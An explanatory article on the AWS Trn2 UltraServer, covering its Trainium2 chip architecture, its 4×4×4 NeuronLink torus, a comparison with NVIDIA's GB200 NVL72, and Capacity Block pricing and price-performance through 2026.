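# The AWS Trn2 UltraServer and Project Rainier

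## What a Trn2 UltraServer is and what AWS says it can do

The Trn2 UltraServer is a computer for training and running large artificial intelligence (AI) models. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, owns the machines and rents them to customers over the internet. Each one connects 64 Trainium2 chips, the second generation of an AI chip that Amazon designs, through a private network called NeuronLink so that they can work closely together on one model. Amazon announced the UltraServer on 3 December 2024 at re:Invent, the annual AWS conference in Las Vegas. On the same day, it made the Trn2 instance, the 16-chip server from which the UltraServer is built, generally available. The UltraServer was initially in preview, so customers had to ask AWS for access.

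### Why one server is not enough

A large language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and the chips need all of them in fast memory while the model runs. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes (TB). One Trn2 instance has about 1.65 TB of fast memory, so the model does not fit. The four instances in an UltraServer have about 6.6 TB, which leaves room for the working data that builds up as the model reads a long text. Training the same model takes several times more memory, because the chips also store a correction for each weight and a running record of past corrections. An UltraServer used for this training is therefore one part of a larger cluster.

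Splitting a model across more chips can also make it respond faster. To produce each token (a word or a piece of one), the chips read the weights out of memory and multiply them by the incoming data. When more chips share the weights, each has less to read, but they have to exchange partial results many times per token, and a slow connection between them cancels the gain. Amazon made a similar argument about training, saying that past a certain point a bigger cluster no longer shortens it because the work does not divide well enough. Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, told the conference that customers could now load a very large model "all into a single node", according to Constellation Research's *AWS scales up Trainium2 with UltraServer, touts Apple, Anthropic as customers*.

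### From core to cluster

The smallest unit of the system is the NeuronCore. As AWS's *NeuronCore-v3 Architecture* sets out, each core has four engines, and each engine handles a different kind of arithmetic:

- The tensor engine multiplies matrices (grids of numbers), which is the bulk of the work in a language model.
- The vector engine computes results that depend on several inputs at once, such as an average.
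- The scalar engine transforms numbers one at a time, for instance by taking an exponential.
- The GPSIMD engine is a group of eight small general-purpose processors. It runs ordinary C code for jobs that suit none of the other engines.

Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen (2024), in *Amazon's AI Self Sufficiency*, a study for the chip-analysis firm SemiAnalysis, estimate that the tensor engine accounts for more than 80% of the power and arithmetic used by a modern language model. They also see a risk in dividing the work among four engines, because Amazon had to fix their proportions well before it knew what future models would need. A model with a different mix of work will leave some engines idle while they wait for others.

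The tensor engine is a systolic array, a grid of simple calculators through which data moves in step with a clock. AWS gives its size as 128 rows by 128 columns, or 16,384 calculators. Each calculator first stores one weight. The input numbers then stream across the grid, and at every tick each calculator multiplies the number passing through by its weight and adds the product to a running sum, which moves on to the next calculator. Finished sums come out at the edge. This design reduces memory traffic because the engine fetches each input number once and uses it 128 times. The clock runs at 2.4 billion ticks a second, according to AWS's *Trainium2 Architecture Guide for NKI*, a manual for programmers who write code directly for the chip. At one multiplication and one addition per calculator per tick, the engine performs about 79 trillion operations a second, which is the speed AWS lists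 for one core in 16-bit arithmetic.

A Trainium2 chip has eight NeuronCores, which share 96 GiB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). (A GiB, or gibibyte, is about 7% more than a gigabyte.) This memory sits beside the processor and can deliver 2.9 TB of data a second. Each core also has its own 28 MB of much faster memory, which holds data until the engines need it. The chip consists of two pieces of silicon, each with two stacks of HBM next to it. Patel and colleagues note that a core reaches the far stacks a little more slowly than the near ones, so programmers who want the last few per cent of speed have to consider where they put their data. Separate small cores handle the traffic with other chips, so arithmetic can continue while data moves. Patel and colleagues put the chip's power draw at roughly 500 watts.

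A 16-chip Trn2 instance is a stack of eight trays with two Trainium2 chips each, under a ninth tray that holds two Intel CPUs. AWS rents this instance in two versions, and AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn2 instances and UltraServers* marks only one of them, trn2u.48xlarge, as able to join an UltraServer. AWS also offers a one-chip size for small jobs.

A Trn2 UltraServer consists of four trn2u instances, with 64 chips and 512 NeuronCores in total. NeuronLink connects the chips within each instance and also links the four instances. Such machines are usually called "rack-scale", but the term fits loosely here because, according to Patel and colleagues, an UltraServer fills two racks. Each rack holds two of the 16-chip servers and, they estimate, draws 24 kilowatts.

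Amazon's phrase "one giant server" is a fair description of the Trainium2 chips, which can pool their memory across all four instances. The software that runs the machine still treats it as four servers, each with its own processors and ordinary memory. Customers who use Kubernetes, a common system for running programs across many servers, had to match up an UltraServer's instances by hand until July 2026, when AWS released a tool in public beta that finds and allocates them automatically.

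The top level is the UltraCluster, in which AWS connects many instances or UltraServers through the Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA), its data-centre network for AI. EFA is slower than NeuronLink but connects many more chips. AWS's *Amazon EC2 UltraServers* describes tens of thousands of chips on one "non-blocking" network, which has enough capacity for every server to send at full speed at once. Project Rainier, the cluster AWS built for the AI company Anthropic, is an UltraCluster of Trn2 UltraServers.

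### The published figures

AWS states the UltraServer's computing power in petaflops. One petaflop here means a thousand trillion arithmetic operations a second. The number means little without the format of the numbers being multiplied. BF16 stores each number in 16 bits and FP8 in 8, so FP8 takes half the memory and rounds more coarsely. On Trainium2 it also runs at twice the speed, because each calculator in the array can hold two FP8 weights and multiply two pairs of numbers per tick. (The chip accepts three variants of FP8, and one of them gets no speed-up.)

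In the table below, the chip figures come from AWS's *Trainium2 Architecture* and the last column comes from AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn2 Architecture*. The multiplication between them is a check on whether the two sources agree.

| | One chip | Times 64 | AWS's figure for the UltraServer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 compute, dense | 1.299 petaflops | 83.1 | 83.2 petaflops |
| BF16 compute, dense | 0.667 petaflops | 42.7 | 42.8 petaflops |
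| HBM capacity | 96 GiB | 6,144 | 6,144 GiB |
| HBM bandwidth | 2.9 TB/s | 185.6 | 185.6 TB/s |

Apart from rounding, every UltraServer figure is 64 times the figure for one chip, so the totals would be the same if the chips were not connected. Any benefit from NeuronLink, which connects them, must be in how much of those totals a real model can use.

The speeds of the individual cores don't quite add up to the speed AWS lists for the chip. Eight cores at 79 trillion BF16 operations a second make 632 trillion, but AWS lists 667 trillion. The gap is also about 35 trillion in FP8, so AWS has probably counted the other three engines along with the tensor engine. That would overstate the matrix-multiplication speed by about 5% in BF16 and 3% in FP8, too little to change any comparison.

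"Dense" means that the chip carries out every multiplication. AWS also quotes higher "sparse" figures, which apply when many of the weights are zero and the chip can skip them. The zeros must follow a regular pattern, for example no more than 4 non-zero weights in every 16. Ordinary models don't have this pattern unless their developers impose it, which can reduce accuracy, so the dense figures are the right ones for comparing machines.

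All of these are peak speeds, and Amazon's announcement uses the words "peak petaflops". A chip reaches its peak only if data arrives fast enough to keep every calculator busy. Patel and colleagues calculate that Trainium2 must perform about 226 BF16 operations for each byte it reads from HBM to reach its peak, and generating text often involves far fewer. When the trillion-weight model answers a single user, the UltraServer must read all 2 TB of weights for each token, which its memory can deliver at most 93 times a second. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so 93 tokens a second uses about 0.19 petaflops, less than half of one per cent of the BF16 peak. The bandwidth figure in the table therefore predicts speed for a single user far better than the petaflops do. The share of the peak used rises when the machine serves many users together, because each reading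 of the weights then serves all of them, and it is much higher in training, where the chips process thousands of tokens at a time.

AWS makes one claim about achieved performance at this level. In its launch post, *Amazon EC2 Trn2 Instances and Trn2 UltraServers for AI/ML training and inference*, Jeff Barr writes that the chip can use 95% of its memory bandwidth because it automatically reorders memory requests. He doesn't say what percentage of its peak arithmetic speed the chip can reach.

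### Where AWS's figures disagree

AWS's figures differ most for sparse compute. Barr's launch post lists up to 332 petaflops of sparse FP8 for the UltraServer, while the technical documentation lists 164. Both figures assume a fourfold gain from skipping zeros, but they apply it to different speeds. The post's figure is four times the dense FP8 speed, while the documentation gives a single sparse speed for FP8 and BF16, which is about four times the dense BF16 speed. AWS says in the programmers' guide that the chip cannot combine its double-speed FP8 mode with sparse multiplication, which probably explains the difference. If so, the maximum is 164 petaflops, because the 332 figure counts two speedups that cannot happen together.

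Even 164 may have been unattainable for some time. In the source file of the same guide, last modified in December 2025, AWS hid the passage that explains sparse multiplication from readers, with a note to restore it "when the NISA API ships". A year after launch, programmers working at that level apparently still lacked the published instruction needed for sparse multiplication.

The sparse figures cause a second confusion, because 83.2 petaflops turns up with two meanings. It is the dense FP8 figure for an UltraServer of 64 chips. In the launch post it is also the sparse FP8 figure for one instance of 16 chips, since four times the chips and four times the speed per chip give the same product. Anyone who meets the number on its own has to find out which machine it describes. (The documentation puts the instance's sparse figure at 41, in line with its lower total.)

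In 2023 AWS said that 100,000 Trainium2 chips would deliver 65 exaflops, or 650 trillion operations a second per chip. That is within 3% of the chip's BF16 speed, so AWS was probably quoting the 16-bit figure. The faster figures that came out a year later were probably for 8-bit operations, though Tom's Hardware took the difference to mean that the 2023 figure had been a conservative estimate.

The remaining discrepancies are small. AWS lists the EFA bandwidth of an UltraServer as 12.8 terabits a second on its product page but 3.2 terabits a second in the technical documentation, where it seems to have repeated the figure for one instance. It gives the memory as "6 TB" in some places and 6,144 GiB in others, although 6,144 GiB is nearly 6.6 TB. It also lists 16 communication cores per chip in one document and 20 in another.

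### When customers could get one

AWS's statements about availability also conflict. AWS's launch notice, *Amazon EC2 Trn2 instances are generally available* (2024), lists Trn2 instances as generally available in the Ohio region and UltraServers as in preview. The later product page describes UltraServers as "available now" in one paragraph and "available in preview" in another, and AWS's overview of all its UltraServers still labels Trn2 UltraServers as in preview.

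The Trn2 UltraServer's preview label is probably out of date, because customers can book one through an ordinary public channel. AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML*, the guide to its scheme for reserving AI servers for a fixed period, lists Trn2 UltraServers as open to reservation only in Ohio. The date of the change is unknown, and there seems to be no dated announcement that the preview ended. AWS's *Document history for the Amazon EC2 Instance Types Guide*, which runs to May 2026, records the Trn2 instances under 3 December 2024 and has no later entry for the UltraServer, but this is weak evidence because the list tracks instance types and an UltraServer is a group of instances.

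AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025) declared the Trn2 UltraServer's successor generally available on 2 December 2025. It lists each Trainium3 chip at 2.52 petaflops in FP8, nearly twice the speed of a Trainium2. Trn2 is still in service. AWS included it in the October 2026 release of Neuron, the software for its AI chips, and in November 2026 added a preview of another tool that runs image and video models on Trn2 instances.

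## How the 64 chips are connected, compared with an NVIDIA NVL72 rack

Each NeuronLink connection runs directly from one Trainium2 chip to another, without a switch, and data for a more distant chip passes through the chips in between. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 rack instead connects its 72 Blackwell graphics processors (GPUs) through a layer of switches. The two machines have nearly the same number of chips, but the wiring affects which models each one runs well.

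### A grid in each instance and rings between them

Inside a Trn2 instance, AWS arranges the 16 chips as a 4 by 4 torus. A torus is a grid in which every row and column wraps round, so the chips at opposite ends of a row or column are directly linked and each chip has exactly four neighbours. Patel and colleagues report that one neighbour shares the chip's tray and connects to it through a track on the circuit board, while the other three are in different trays and connect through copper wiring at the back of the server.

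AWS joins four instances into an UltraServer by linking the chips in the same position in each instance into a ring. The top-left chip of the first instance connects to the top-left chip of the second, and so on to the fourth, which connects back to the first. There are 16 of these rings, one for each position in the grid. Each chip gains two neighbours, and the 64 chips form a 4 by 4 by 4 torus.

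NeuronLink uses the electrical standard of PCI Express 5.0, the connection that joins the parts of an ordinary server. One lane carries 32 gigabits a second in each direction. A link inside an instance has 32 lanes, or 128 gigabytes (GB) a second, and a ring link has 16 lanes, or 64 GB a second. The total for one chip is therefore:

4 × 128 + 2 × 64 = 640 GB/s each way

AWS lists 1,024 GB/s per chip within an instance and 256 GB/s between instances. These add up to 1,280 GB/s, twice NeuronLink's 640 GB/s, so AWS is evidently counting both directions. Outside the UltraServer, each chip has 200 gigabits a second of EFA bandwidth, or 25 GB/s, about 1/26 of NeuronLink's 640 GB/s.

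### Why the rings are slower

Each chip has 32 lanes available for links to other instances. Amazon divided them into two half-speed links, which are needed to connect four instances in a ring, for a total of 64 chips. Putting all 32 lanes into one full-speed link would have given every link 128 GB/s, but would have connected only two instances, for a total of 32 chips.

Patel and colleagues think the larger machine is probably much better for training and running the biggest language models. They give no calculation, but 64 chips hold twice as many weights as 32 and can read them twice as fast, which supports their view. Communication between instances is slower, so programmers have good reason to keep the heaviest traffic inside one instance.

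The lanes can carry EFA instead of NeuronLink, and Patel and colleagues suspect that Amazon and Anthropic compromised on how to divide them. They say an ordinary Trn2 instance has up to 800 gigabits a second of EFA bandwidth per chip, and the UltraServer has only a quarter of that because its rings use the rest. AWS, however, lists 3,200 gigabits a second for both versions of the instance, which is 200 per chip.

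Distance also constrained the design. Two of the 16-chip servers fit in one rack, so each ring stays within about two metres, short enough for copper cables with signal-boosting electronics. With one server per rack, the ring would have spanned four racks and needed optical links, which Patel and colleagues expect would have been far more expensive and less reliable. They also sketch a 256-chip version that AWS could build with copper by extending each ring along a row of 16 servers. Google arranges its own AI chips in cubes of the same 4 by 4 by 4 shape, but with equal bandwidth on all three axes and optical switches between cubes.

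### One switch against six hops

An NVL72 rack has 18 trays of four GPUs and nine trays of two switches, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware*, a guide to its own DGX version of the rack. Each switch has 72 ports, enough for one link to every GPU, and any GPU can reach any other through a single switch. NVIDIA puts the total bandwidth of these links at 130 TB/s. That is 1.8 TB/s per GPU, or 900 GB/s in each direction.

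The NVL72 has only 1.4 times the UltraServer's bandwidth per chip, but the two differ more in how far data must travel. On a ring of four, the farthest chip is two hops away. The UltraServer's torus has three axes, so data may need six hops to cross it, and needs about three on average. Each hop adds a delay and takes up link bandwidth that other data could have used.

A torus suits dense models well. In these models every token uses all the weights, and the chips that share the work mostly need to add up their partial results, which they can do by passing running totals from neighbour to neighbour. Patel, Nishball and Chu (2025), in *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive*, conclude that switches give dense models little extra speed and cost more.

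The torus is a bigger disadvantage for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many smaller networks, called experts, and select only a few of them for each token. The experts sit on different chips, so every chip may have to send tokens to every other chip and get the results back. This pattern is called all-to-all traffic. Patel and colleagues write in the same study that a torus runs short of bandwidth for this traffic as messages grow from 16 kilobytes to 1 megabyte, which happens when the machine processes more requests together.

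The ring links limit all-to-all traffic on the Trn2 UltraServer to about 128 GB/s per chip, a fifth of the chip's 640 GB/s total. Counting the chip itself, the four chips on its ring are 0, 1, 1 and 2 steps away, an average of one. If a chip spreads its data evenly over the whole machine, each byte therefore uses one ring link on average, and a chip's two ring links carry 128 GB/s between them. A GPU in the NVL72 can in principle use its full 900 GB/s, about seven times as much. Real programs will fall short of both limits. Developers can reduce traffic on Trainium2's ring links by keeping each group of experts inside one instance, but then fewer chips share the experts.

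According to SemiAnalysis, the single-switch design is why the NVL72 dominates in serving large mixture-of-experts models when developers spread the experts over dozens of chips.

Trainium2 does have one advantage in communication because it uses separate cores to move data between chips. On NVIDIA's GPUs, the programs that do this run on the same cores as the arithmetic, so engineers have to tune how many cores each gets. Patel and colleagues consider Trainium2's design much cleaner. Separate cores make the links easier to use fully but don't make them faster.

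### The two machines in figures

The UltraServer power figure in this table is an estimate by Patel and colleagues. The other figures come from AWS and NVIDIA or were calculated by multiplying their figures.

| | Trn2 UltraServer | GB200 NVL72 | NVL72 relative to UltraServer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 64 | 72 | 1.1 times |
| FP8 compute, dense | 83.2 petaflops | 360 petaflops | 4.3 times |
| BF16 compute, dense | 42.8 petaflops | 180 petaflops | 4.2 times |
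| HBM capacity | 6.6 TB | 13.4 TB | 2.0 times |
| HBM bandwidth | 185.6 TB/s | 576 TB/s | 3.1 times |
| Chip-to-chip bandwidth, both directions | 82 TB/s | 130 TB/s | 1.6 times |
| Racks | 2 | 1 | half |
| Power | about 48 kW | about 120 kW | 2.5 times |

NVIDIA's specification table lists 720 petaflops for FP8, but that is the sparse figure, and the dense speed is half that. insideHPC's *AWS Announces AI Servers with NVIDIA Blackwell* reports that AWS quotes 360 petaflops for the GB200 NVL72 systems it rents out. AWS also calls these systems UltraServers, so the name doesn't always refer to a system with Amazon chips.

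*Amazon's AI Resurgence* (Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues, 2025) says a GB200 chip is 3.85 times as fast as a Trainium2 chip in 16-bit arithmetic, but dividing the speeds it uses, 2,500 and 667 trillion operations a second, gives 3.75. The gap between the whole machines is wider because the NVL72 has eight more chips.

NVIDIA has since released two more racks. The GB300 NVL72 has the same FP8 speed and memory bandwidth as the GB200 but more memory, about 20 TB (SemiAnalysis, *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*). The Vera Rubin NVL72, which AWS began renting out on 1 December 2026 (Haranas, 2026, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*), is a much larger step. In *Vera Rubin*, Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) give NVIDIA's target as 22 TB/s of memory bandwidth per GPU and expect the first shipments to reach about 20 TB/s. At either speed, the rack's total memory bandwidth is roughly eight times the UltraServer's.

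### Arithmetic intensity

The NVL72's lead is closer to 3.1 times for jobs limited by memory bandwidth and closer to 4.3 times for jobs limited by arithmetic speed. Which limit applies depends on the job's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it performs for each byte it reads from memory. Memory bandwidth is the limit when that number is below the machine's peak speed divided by its memory bandwidth, which in dense FP8 is about 448 operations per byte for the UltraServer and 625 for the NVL72.

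Consider a dense model with 400 billion weights in FP8, which take up 400 GB. Reading them all once, as each token for a single user requires, takes at least:

- UltraServer: 400 GB ÷ 185.6 TB/s = about 2.2 milliseconds
- NVL72: 400 GB ÷ 576 TB/s = about 0.7 milliseconds

The arithmetic, at two operations per weight, would take the UltraServer only about 0.01 milliseconds at peak speed. Memory bandwidth therefore limits the speed, and the NVL72 is 3.1 times as fast.

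Serving more users at once raises the arithmetic intensity. The UltraServer reaches its balance point at about 224 users and the NVL72 at about 312. Above the higher figure, arithmetic speed limits both machines and the NVL72's lead grows to 4.3 times. This calculation leaves out the network and the memory taken up by each user's text, both of which slow a real system.

The UltraServer therefore compares best with the NVL72 on work that reads a lot of memory and does little arithmetic. Patel and colleagues argue that Amazon may have been right to design for this. They put rival chips from Google and NVIDIA at 300 to 560 BF16 operations per byte, compared with 226 for Trainium2, and note that mixture-of-experts models do little arithmetic for the weights they load. These models benefit from the UltraServer's memory bandwidth, but they also produce all-to-all traffic, which the torus handles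 badly.

### Power and cooling

The UltraServer draws 48 kilowatts (kW) for 64 chips, or about 750 watts per chip, including each chip's share of the processors, network and fans. The NVL72 draws 120 kW by NVIDIA's figure, or about 1,670 watts per GPU, but it delivers about 3.0 petaflops of dense FP8 compute per kilowatt, compared with 1.7 for the UltraServer.

Its lead in memory bandwidth per kilowatt is only 24%, and even that is uncertain. Supermicro's *datasheet SuperCluster GB200 NVL72* lists an operating power of 125 to 135 kW for the company's version of the rack, which would reduce the lead to between 10% and 19%. NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* calls for 1.2 megawatts for a group of eight racks, or 150 kW each, which would eliminate the lead. That figure is for planning data centres, though, and probably includes a margin the racks rarely use.

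The UltraServer spreads its heat over two racks, and air is enough to cool them. Patel and colleagues expected AWS to place the racks in enclosed rows, with cool air entering at the front and hot air leaving through a chimney at the back. The NVL72 uses five times as much power per rack. Liquid running through metal plates cools its GPUs and CPUs, and fans cool the rest.

Air cooling lets AWS install Trainium2 in a type of building it already knows how to construct quickly. Ontiveros and colleagues describe the data centres for these chips as having the same design as AWS's ordinary ones from five years earlier. AWS says, however, that it can also fit the liquid cooling for its NVIDIA racks in both existing and new data centres.

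### When a chip fails

Chips in a torus pass data along for one another, so a failed chip breaks the paths that run through it. Patel and colleagues argue that one failure therefore stops all 64 chips in an UltraServer from doing useful work, because the common AI software frameworks need a complete block of chips. In the 256-chip version they describe, one failure would stop all 256.

The argument is strongest for a job that needs the whole UltraServer. The three instances without the fault still have complete 4 by 4 grids, so smaller jobs could presumably run on them. Broken links are also less serious than broken chips, since software can often route data around them. Patel and colleagues expected very few link failures, because copper cables typically last around 100 million hours between failures, against 1 to 10 million for optical ones. They made this forecast on launch day, before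 AWS had run the machines at scale.

In the NVL72, no GPU relays data for another, so losing one need not cut off the rest. But Patel and colleagues report in their Trainium3 study that the copper wiring at the back of GB200 racks has been unreliable and slow to repair, and that operators must clear all work from a rack before replacing a switch tray.

### Amazon's move to switches

Amazon dropped the torus in the UltraServers it built for its next chip, Trainium3. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn3 Architecture* describes a 64-chip and a 144-chip version, both of which use a new component called NeuronSwitch. AWS says the new layout particularly suits mixture-of-experts models, which gain least from the torus. The 144-chip version delivers 362 petaflops of dense 8-bit compute, almost exactly as much as the GB200 NVL72, which has half as many chips.

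AWS calls the connections "all-to-all", but in the first machines, data may need three hops to cross the 64-chip version and four to cross the 144-chip one. Patel and colleagues explain that AWS chose switches with few ports for these machines because those switches were available soonest. AWS told them that the extra hops cause no problem, since the chips forward data automatically. Later switches with more ports will let any chip in a rack of the 64-chip version reach any other in that rack in one hop.

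The new design also addresses some of the weaknesses in cooling and repair. The 64-chip version is still air-cooled, so AWS can install it where there is no liquid cooling, while the 144-chip version is liquid-cooled. Each chip has 80 lanes to the wiring at the back of the rack but uses only 64, leaving 16 spare if a cable or switch fails. Patel and colleagues expect the 64-chip version to be large enough for mixture-of-experts models of two to three trillion weights, and the larger version to bring a real benefit above four trillion.

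*AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) tested the air-cooled version by replaying real sessions of AI coding agents. That version gave more performance for its cost than every other system tested except Vera Rubin. Trainium3 also has faster memory and newer software, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the switches.

Amazon plans to release Trainium4 in the second half of 2027. It will connect up to 1,152 chips in one scale-up domain, 18 times as many as the Trn2 UltraServer, according to 智东西's Chinese-language report from AWS's 2026 conference, *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026).

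## What it costs, and whether it is cheaper than NVIDIA's systems

At the rates AWS published in August 2026, a Trn2 UltraServer costs about 19% less than a GB200 NVL72 for the same peak FP8 compute and about 42% less for the same memory bandwidth. These figures rely on an estimated price for the UltraServer, because AWS doesn't publish one. They also assume that customers can use the same fraction of each machine's peak speed, which depends heavily on software.

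### How AWS rents the machines

AWS rents both machines through Capacity Blocks, its reservation scheme, and charges in advance. Customers can book up to eight weeks before the start and can't cancel. A block lasts from one to 14 days, or a whole number of weeks up to 26, according to AWS's *How Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks work*. Customers pay the rate in force on the day they book.

If a reserved UltraServer develops a fault, AWS notifies the customer but generally leaves the machine running. To get it repaired, the customer has to shut down every instance in the block and open a support case.

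The rates below come from AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* as of 2 August 2026. The H200 is an NVIDIA GPU from the generation before Blackwell, and P5e and P5en are AWS servers that use it.

| System | Chips | Price per hour | Per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trn2 instance | 16 Trainium2 | $35.76 | $2.235 |
| GB200 NVL72 | 72 Blackwell | $761.90 | $10.58 |
| P6-B200 | 8 Blackwell | $98.84 | $12.36 |
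| P5e | 8 H200 | $47.76 | $5.97 |
| P5en (US regions) | 8 H200 | $54.92 | $6.87 |

Customers can reserve a Trn2 UltraServer, but AWS lists no rate for one. SageMaker, AWS's managed service for building AI models, has a separate reservation scheme, but *Reserve Flexible Training Plans for ML workloads* lists only NVIDIA UltraServers. The best available substitute is the price of four Trn2 instances, $143.04 an hour. At that rate, the shortest possible rental, one day, would cost about $3,400, compared with about $18,300 for NVIDIA's NVL72.

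### What a dollar buys

This table divides the hourly prices by the peak speeds and memory sizes of the two machines.

| Price per hour | Trn2 UltraServer (four instances) | GB200 NVL72 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole machine | $143.04 | $761.90 | 81% less |
| Per petaflop, dense FP8 | $1.72 | $2.12 | 19% less |
| Per petaflop, dense BF16 | $3.34 | $4.23 | 21% less |
| Per TB/s of memory bandwidth | $0.77 | $1.32 | 42% less |
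| Per TB of HBM | $21.67 | $56.86 | 62% less |

AWS may charge extra for the NeuronLink connections between the four instances. In July 2025 it did so for NVIDIA's larger NVL72, which cost 17% more per unit of compute than AWS's eight-GPU Blackwell servers, according to The Next Platform's *Sizing Up AWS “Blackwell” GPU Systems Against Prior GPUs And Trainiums*. The same premium would raise the UltraServer's price to about $167 an hour, or $2.01 per FP8 petaflop, still slightly below the NVL72's. The UltraServer would lose its price advantage in compute at a premium of 23% and in bandwidth at 72%.

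Serving the dense 400-billion-weight model described earlier to 200 users at once, at peak memory speed, would cost at least $0.43 per million tokens on the UltraServer and $0.73 on the NVL72. With enough users that arithmetic speed becomes the limit, these minimums fall to $0.38 and $0.47. Real costs are higher on both systems.

The comparison changes if a model can run in FP4, a format that stores each number in 4 bits. Blackwell GPUs run FP4 at twice their FP8 speed, so the NVL72's price falls to about $1.06 per petaflop. Trainium2 has no FP4 mode, so its price stays at $1.72. The Next Platform therefore concludes that NVIDIA's raw compute is cheaper for any application that keeps its accuracy in FP4.

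Storing weights in FP4 instead of FP8 also halves the memory traffic needed to read them. For this task, the NVL72's effective cost would be $0.66 per TB/s of FP8-equivalent bandwidth, below the UltraServer's $0.77. Programmers could in principle store weights in 4 bits on Trainium2 too, but the chip would have to do extra work to expand them before each multiplication.

### Which prices rose in 2026

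The Next Platform made a similar comparison in July 2025, for a 90-day rental. A teraflop (a thousandth of a petaflop) of dense FP8 compute cost $3.72 on Trainium2, $3.91 on the P6-B200 and $4.57 on the GB200 NVL72. That works out to $1.72 an hour per petaflop for Trainium2 and $2.12 for the NVL72, the same as in August 2026. The Next Platform put half an NVL72 rack at $822,856 for the 90 days, or $380.95 an hour, the same half-rack rate AWS listed a year later.

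AWS raised other Capacity Block prices twice in between. InfoQ's *AWS Hikes EC2 Capacity Block Rates by 15%* (2026) reports that the January rise covered Trn2 instances as well as NVIDIA ones. It was probably mistaken about Trn2, because a 15% increase would have taken the instance to about $41 an hour, and AWS would have had to reverse it by August. InfoQ also quotes an engineer at the software company Snowflake who thought the rise was focused on H200 servers. ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices* reports that rates for those servers rose from $34.61 to $39.80 for the P5e and from $36.18 to $41.61 for the P5en.

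The second rise, of about 20%, took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Converge Digest's *AWS Raises EC2 Prices by About 20% for AI GPU Reservations* (2026). This rise exactly accounts for the P5e's August rate of $47.76. The P5en's rate rose by 20% in Europe and Asia but by 32% in the US.

The P6-B200 also became roughly 50% more expensive between July 2025 and August 2026. The Next Platform's figures imply that the July 2025 price was about $65 an hour. Over the same period, Trn2's advantage over the P6-B200 in FP8 compute per dollar grew from about 5% to about 60%. The NVL72's price did not change, so it is now cheaper per GPU than the eight-GPU P6-B200.

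AWS scheduled its next price update for October 2026. There seem to be no press reports of what it changed, so current rates may differ.

### The claim of 30 to 40% better price performance

When AWS launched Trn2 instances in December 2024, it said they offered 30 to 40% better price performance than its P5e and P5en instances. AWS still made the claim on its product page in June 2026. P5e and P5en instances use NVIDIA H200 GPUs in groups of eight, so the claim doesn't apply to the NVL72.

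Peak speeds and list prices allow a rough comparison. An H200 has a peak speed of about 0.99 petaflops in dense BF16 and twice that in FP8, with 4.8 TB/s of memory bandwidth. The table shows how much more compute and memory bandwidth a dollar buys on a Trn2 instance than on an H200, using H200 prices from before January 2026 and from August 2026.

| Extra per dollar on Trn2 | P5e, 2025 | P5en, 2025 | P5e, Aug 2026 | P5en (US), Aug 2026 |
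|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 compute | 30% | 36% | 80% | 107% |
| FP8 compute | 27% | 33% | 75% | 102% |
| Memory bandwidth | 17% | 22% | 61% | 86% |

At 2025 prices, the BF16 results fall within AWS's range and the FP8 results come close, so AWS's claim is believable for peak compute, though the match doesn't show how AWS arrived at it. For work limited by memory bandwidth, the advantage was smaller, about 20%.

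By August 2026 the Trn2 instance's advantage on paper had grown far beyond 40%, entirely because H200 servers had become more expensive.

### Renting without a reservation

The opposite is true for customers who rent on demand, by the hour and with no commitment. CloudPrice's *p5en.48xlarge vs trn2.48xlarge* lists the Trn2 instance only in Hyderabad, India, at $103.16 an hour as of October 2026, while the P5en costs $63.30 an hour in its cheapest listed regions. Vantage's *trn2.48xlarge* gives the same Trn2 price. At these rates, a dollar buys about 19% less FP8 compute and 26% less memory bandwidth on Trn2 than on the P5en.

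Part of the reason is that AWS made NVIDIA servers cheaper on demand. AWS's *Pricing and usage model updates for Amazon EC2 instances* (2025) announced cuts of up to 26% for the P5en and up to 45% for the older P5 from June 2025. The Trn2 on-demand price is nearly three times its Capacity Block rate, so paying it makes sense only for short or unplanned jobs.

Neither kind of price guarantees that a machine is available. InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold out through 2027, with On-Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said AWS's large committed capacity was mostly sold out through 2027. AWS holds some capacity back for on-demand customers, but users reported trouble getting even ordinary servers on demand. Availability may therefore matter more than price to a customer who needs chips next week.

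### What the machines cost their owner

A rental price includes AWS's profit, which may differ between its own chips and NVIDIA's. Analysts therefore also estimate the total cost of ownership, which is what the owner spends to buy, house, power and run a machine over its life.

On this measure, Ontiveros and colleagues found in September 2025 that NVIDIA had a clear lead in cost per "effective" training petaflop, while Trainium2 was highly competitive in cost per TB/s of memory bandwidth and per million tokens generated. The bandwidth and token results are consistent with the rental prices, but the training result seems to contradict them, because a petaflop of Trainium2 costs less to rent than a petaflop of Blackwell.

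Two things could explain the difference. An effective petaflop presumably measures the speed that training jobs achieve, and Trainium2 may achieve a smaller share of its peak speed than NVIDIA's chips do. AWS may also accept a lower profit on Trainium2 to attract customers. The published findings don't distinguish between these explanations.

For customers who rent, only the first matters. At the August 2026 prices, the UltraServer is cheaper for FP8 training if its utilisation is at least 81% of the NVL72's. For instance, a training job that ran at 40% of peak on the NVL72 would need to run at about 33% of peak on the UltraServer.

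### Measured speed

Tests would show how much of its peak performance each machine achieves, but the most recent ones are of Trainium3. The November 2026 test by Chen and colleagues was part of InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's public benchmark of how fast and cheaply AI systems generate text. The test used the cost of owning the hardware, not the price of renting it, so the result doesn't show what an AWS customer would save.

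It also can't replace a test of Trainium2, which has slower memory than Trainium3 and no switches. However, Chen and colleagues found that Trainium3 can reach its peak memory bandwidth even when it moves data in small pieces, which they say NVIDIA's GPUs cannot do. Because the chips come from the same family, this makes AWS's claim of 95% bandwidth use on Trainium2 easier to believe, but the number still comes from AWS.

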